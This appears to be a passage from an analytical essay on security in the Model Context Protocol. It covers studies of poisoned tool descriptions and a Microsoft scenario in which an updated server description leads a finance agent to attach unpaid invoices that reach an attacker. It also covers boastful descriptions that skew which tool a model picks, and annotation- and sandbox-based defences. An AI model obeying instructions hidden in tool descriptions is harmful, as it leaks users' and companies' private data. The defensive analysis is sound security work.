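Of the 28 results, 16 were safe and 5 were unsafe, 4 of them in Cursor. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. But Cursor ran a mix of models on its default setting, while Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue and (for at least some tests) Cline ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusals. The application did make some difference, since Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the private files in Claude Desktop, but the result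 in Claude Code was only partly safe. The script column is harder to interpret because Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly told to.

A newer, less reassuring figure comes from a January 2026 paper that automated the writing of such attacks. Its highest success rate across 12 agents was 84.2%, according to SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, a post on a vendor's website. None of these tests includes models from later in 2026, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed against current models.

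The rate at which a model obeys poisoned tool descriptions would have to be very low to be acceptable, because the client loads the descriptions into every conversation. At one conversation in a thousand, a shop with 1,000 conversations a day would have about one incident a day.

### What clients check and what users see

Five of the seven applications in Huang and colleagues' study accepted tool descriptions without scanning them for suspicious text, so only the model could protect the user's files from a poisoned description. The other two, Cline and Gemini CLI, scanned descriptions only partially.

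Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found much the same in the four applications they examined (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). Each passes the tool descriptions to the model and then runs whatever tool the model selects, without independently checking the tool or its arguments. The applications would even try to call a tool that no longer existed except in the conversation's history.

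Users might catch some attacks if they could see the arguments an agent sends to a tool. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients show these inputs before the call to prevent data leaks. When Invariant Labs tested Cursor, the confirmation dialog hid the stolen key even in its extended view. Huang and colleagues gave only Cline a high rating for showing arguments, and even Cline made users scroll sideways to read long ones. Applications also let users turn off confirmation for some or all tools.

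It isn't clear how common poisoned descriptions are outside the laboratory. Li and Gao's scanner flagged 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, compared with 833 that had exploitable flaws in their code. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers that reported tool poisoning in 5.5%, or about 100 servers. The two studies probably counted different things, and a suspicious description may just be badly written.

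### An update to an approved tool

In a post on 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described an attack on a company's finance team. The team's agent answers questions about suppliers. It can read the company's records and call an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the service has approved that server, but nobody has done a separate security review.

A developer then updates the outside server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now includes instructions for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each request, supposedly to detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question, the agent follows the instructions, and the server returns a plausible answer while passing the invoice data to the attacker.

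Microsoft says attackers have used these techniques against a growing range of companies' agents in 2026, but it names no victim, so the scenario is best read as an illustration. It is useful because the agent stays within its permissions, since the analyst is allowed to see the invoices and the agent is allowed to call the server. A stored hash of the definition would have revealed that it had changed, but somebody would still have needed to read the new text.

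Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent's operator gives the model. It also recommends screening descriptions for commands that don't belong in documentation, and sells a product for this. Such screening is difficult because good descriptions contain commands too. The schema of `refund_order` includes the instruction "A new key for each intended refund", and the shop might reasonably add that the agent should look up the order first.

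A filter could instead test whether a description stays on the subject of its own tool. It may explain how to call the tool, but it should not need to mention private files, another server's tools, or what to hide from the user. That rule would catch both of Invariant Labs' demonstrations and probably Microsoft's scenario. However, a refund tool's developer could get the same kind of data without any command, by adding an argument called `recent_orders` and describing it as "the customer's recent orders, for fraud screening". The model would fill it in, as it would any other argument. This description is neither false nor off the subject, so somebody has to judge whether a refund tool needs that information.

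### Descriptions that attract more calls

A supplier can also influence the agent without hiding anything. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models a request and two identical tools, one with a phrase added to its description. The table shows how often each model made a correct call to the edited tool and to the original. A model could call both, so the figures need not add up to 100%.

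| Added to one description | GPT-4.1, edited | GPT-4.1, original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited | Qwen2.5-7B, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most effective, and to be called whenever possible | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| Actively maintained | 79.7% | 18.6% | 47.7% | 27.1% |
| Developed by Google | 66.7% | 46.5% | 37.4% | 37.6% |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 57.9% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| An example of how to use the tool | 47.3% | 41.9% | 46.7% | 29.3% |

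Only the usage example helps the model with the call. A claim to be the most effective tool takes no effort to write, but it brought the edited tool more than seven times as many correct calls as the original. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times. Across a wider set of ten models, tools edited with similar claims received correct calls in 81.8% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the originals.

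The order of the tools mattered about as much as the wording. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so Faghih and colleagues tested every pair in both orders. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and boasts in a tool's description may influence stronger models less. But when two tools are identical except for a boast, a model has no other basis for choosing between them.

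If two companies offered the shop a refund tool, the worse tool could get most of the calls this way. Behaviour checks would not help unless somebody turned "most effective" into a testable claim. A filter could delete such phrases, but it would have trouble with "actively maintained", which may be true and relevant.

### What use is an untrusted claim?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires clients to treat its four tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client decides which servers to trust. According to MCP's March 2026 blog post, most clients trust any server the user has installed, so the rule has little effect.

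The rule is a compromise from the original discussion of annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought annotations would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title but especially those about how the tool operates. The specification kept the annotations and called them hints.

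In the March post, the maintainers defend hints as one of several inputs to a policy. A company that runs its own servers can rely on their annotations, while someone who installs a stranger's server should treat them as information at best. They also argue that a hint doesn't need to be perfectly trustworthy if the policy compares it with other signals. This is reasonable as long as those signals don't also come from the tool's author.

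Another argument for labeling tools is that the danger often lies in a combination of them. The programmer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of the content can get the agent to send the private data out. None of the tools has to be dangerous by itself, so a client needs at least a rough label for each one to notice that a session has all three abilities.

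NHIMG, which publishes security guidance, instead holds whoever operates the registry, gateway or policy system that acts on a tool's labels responsible for verifying them. Unlike the tool's author, these operators are in a position to refuse the tool. But the official registry leaves such checks to others, and a verified label may become false with the next update. Checking labels would be more realistic for a company's own gateway, with a few dozen approved tools, than for a public registry with thousands.

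### The open proposals

Three proposals would extend the annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group to discuss them, listed all three as drafts in April 2026.

| Proposal | What it would add |
|---|---|
| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Labels for how sensitive or trustworthy data is, including on a tool's results |
| SEP-1984, Comprehensive Tool Annotations | A wider set of labels for companies' policies and for what users see |
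| SEP-1862, Tool Resolution | A request the client can make before a call, to get annotations for those particular arguments |

None of the three proposals had become part of the protocol by late 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations in the July version, and the protocol's index listed none of the three as accepted or final on 28 November. The discussion group can only make recommendations. A working group has to bring a proposal to the core maintainers, according to the protocol's guidelines.

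SEP-1913 gives the most detailed picture so far of what the labels might look like. The experimental code in kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* lets a server declare whether it handles credentials or health, personal or financial data, where its inputs and outputs go, and how serious a call's outcome could be. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses similar ideas, including an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out and a `reversibleHint` for tools whose effects can be undone. For `refund_order`, `egressHint` would be more informative than `openWorldHint`, which doesn't distinguish between tools that read from the web and tools that send data to it.

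When SEP-1984 was still an early draft, Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected that he couldn't see how the annotations would change a client's behavior. SEP-1862 has a clearer use. A server currently has to mark a tool that both reads and deletes files as destructive for every call, but under this proposal it could mark a particular call as read-only.

All three would let servers declare more without ensuring that the declarations are true. A server that falsely claims to be read-only could just as easily make a false claim about a single call.

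### Claims that only add restrictions

Spahr-Summers's question has at least a partial answer. A client can safely act on a claim it doesn't trust if acting on it only takes permissions away. Suppose the shop has another tool, `look_up_order`, whose author marks it as read-only and closed to the outside world. The client can run it with a database account that can't write and with no access to the internet. In symbols:

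```
base       what the client would allow if the author made no claims
limit(c)   everything a tool could need if claim c were true

allowed  =  base ∩ limit(c1) ∩ … ∩ limit(cn)  ⊆  base
```

Each claim can only reduce the tool's permissions, so a false claim never gives the tool more than it would have had anyway. The maintainers' post says a read-only claim from an untrusted server isn't actionable, because a client should skip the confirmation dialog only if it believes the claim. That is true of skipping the dialog, but a client can still use an untrusted claim to choose the database account.

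| Claim | Restriction | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | A database account that can only read | The database refuses the write |
| `destructiveHint: false` | An account that can add records but not change or delete them | The database refuses the deletion |
| `openWorldHint: false` | No connections outside the shop | The connection fails |
| `idempotentHint: true` | None | The customer may get a second refund |

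The last claim, that a call is safe to repeat, doesn't fit the method, because its only use is to let the agent repeat the call, which means doing more because of the claim. So the only annotation of `refund_order` that could cost money still needs a test or a trusted author, while the others don't.

For the other three, the client can rely on enforcement instead of trust. Once `look_up_order` has a read-only account, the client could let it run without a prompt, because the database prevents any change to the orders. The maintainers say guarantees belong in sandboxes and network controls, and here the hint only selects the settings. A refused write also shows that the author made a mistake or lied.

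### Where the restrictions fail

A malicious author can leave the annotations out. The tool then gets everything in `base`, which for a local server is often the user's full access to the machine. Unless `base` is very small, restrictions based on claims would mostly catch honest mistakes. The client could instead start every tool with no permissions and treat a declaration as a request, as phones do with access to the address book. But granting a request adds a permission, so someone has to decide whether the tool should have it.

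A strict sandbox would sometimes break legitimate tools. For example, a read-only tool might keep a small cache on disk, and the sandbox would stop it from writing the file. If the tool is badly written, it might hide the refusal and return an empty list, and the agent would tell the customer that the order doesn't exist. The client should therefore record refused operations itself instead of relying on the tool's reply. Servers that offer several tools also usually run as one program with one set of credentials, so the shop might have to run two copies of the server to give `look_up_order` a read-only account and `refund_order` a different one.

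When a tool runs on a remote server, the client controls only what it sends. If an outside company runs `refund_order`, the shop can give it a key that the payment provider accepts for refunds but not for new charges. GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users have turned on, similarly limits what an agent can do through GitHub's server. But no credential controls what the outside company does with the customer's details. In Microsoft's scenario, the agent leaked invoices in a call to a server the team had approved. To prevent this, the client would have had to inspect the call's arguments, for example by rejecting any outside the approved schema. An attacker could still have put the invoices in an existing text field.

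This method does little for tools that need broad access. If a tool that runs shell commands is accurately described as able to change anything and contact anyone, the description gives no basis for restricting it. `refund_order` has the same problem on a smaller scale, since three of its annotations describe the worst case. Its contract is more useful. The shop could use the `changes only` line to set up a database account that can write only to the refund records and keys, and the `sends only` line to write a network rule that allows connections only to the payment provider. A server under those limits could still pay a customer twice, but it couldn't delete an order or contact a data broker directly.

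None of this stops poisoning, because a poisoned tool with no network access or write permission can still have a description that leads the model to send private data through a trusted email tool. The restrictions would have to apply to the agent, as in Microsoft's principle of "least agency", which means limiting how much an agent may do on its own as well as what it can access. For example, the agent could need approval for any outgoing message after it has read untrusted content. But the client loads tool descriptions before the user types anything, so if unreviewed descriptions count as untrusted content, every session would need this approval from the start, and people would soon approve messages without reading them.

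### Choosing a tool without relying on its description

An agent can't ignore the descriptions that suppliers write, because the model would then have to choose tools by name and schema, which come from the same supplier and contain less information. Fuller descriptions raised success rates in the rewriting experiment by Hasan and colleagues, so the text contains information that the agent needs. Treating it as untrusted has to mean using it as evidence without obeying it, and models don't do this reliably.

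For a small set of tools, the operator can replace the suppliers' descriptions with its own. Somebody at the shop writes the description of `refund_order` from the contract, and the model never sees the supplier's version. This removes hidden instructions and boasts, but not necessarily false claims, since the new author may believe them too. It also takes time whenever the tool changes. A language model could prepare a draft for a person to review, preferably a model with no tools and no private data, so that a malicious original could do little more than spoil the draft.

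This doesn't work for an agent that searches thousands of public tools for one it has never used. It needs the suppliers' descriptions at least to make a shortlist, and a poisoned description can do harm as soon as the model reads it. A search program that compares texts without following instructions could make the shortlist instead, although suppliers would probably learn to write descriptions that it ranks highly, as they do for web search engines.

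The final choice can depend on something the supplier didn't write, such as test results. If two refund tools are on the shortlist and only one has passed the retry tests, ordinary code can pick that one before the model sees either description. If both have passed, the client can shuffle them so that neither always benefits from being listed first. A small drawback is that shuffling can keep applications from reusing work the model has already done on the list, which is why the specification recommends a fixed order.
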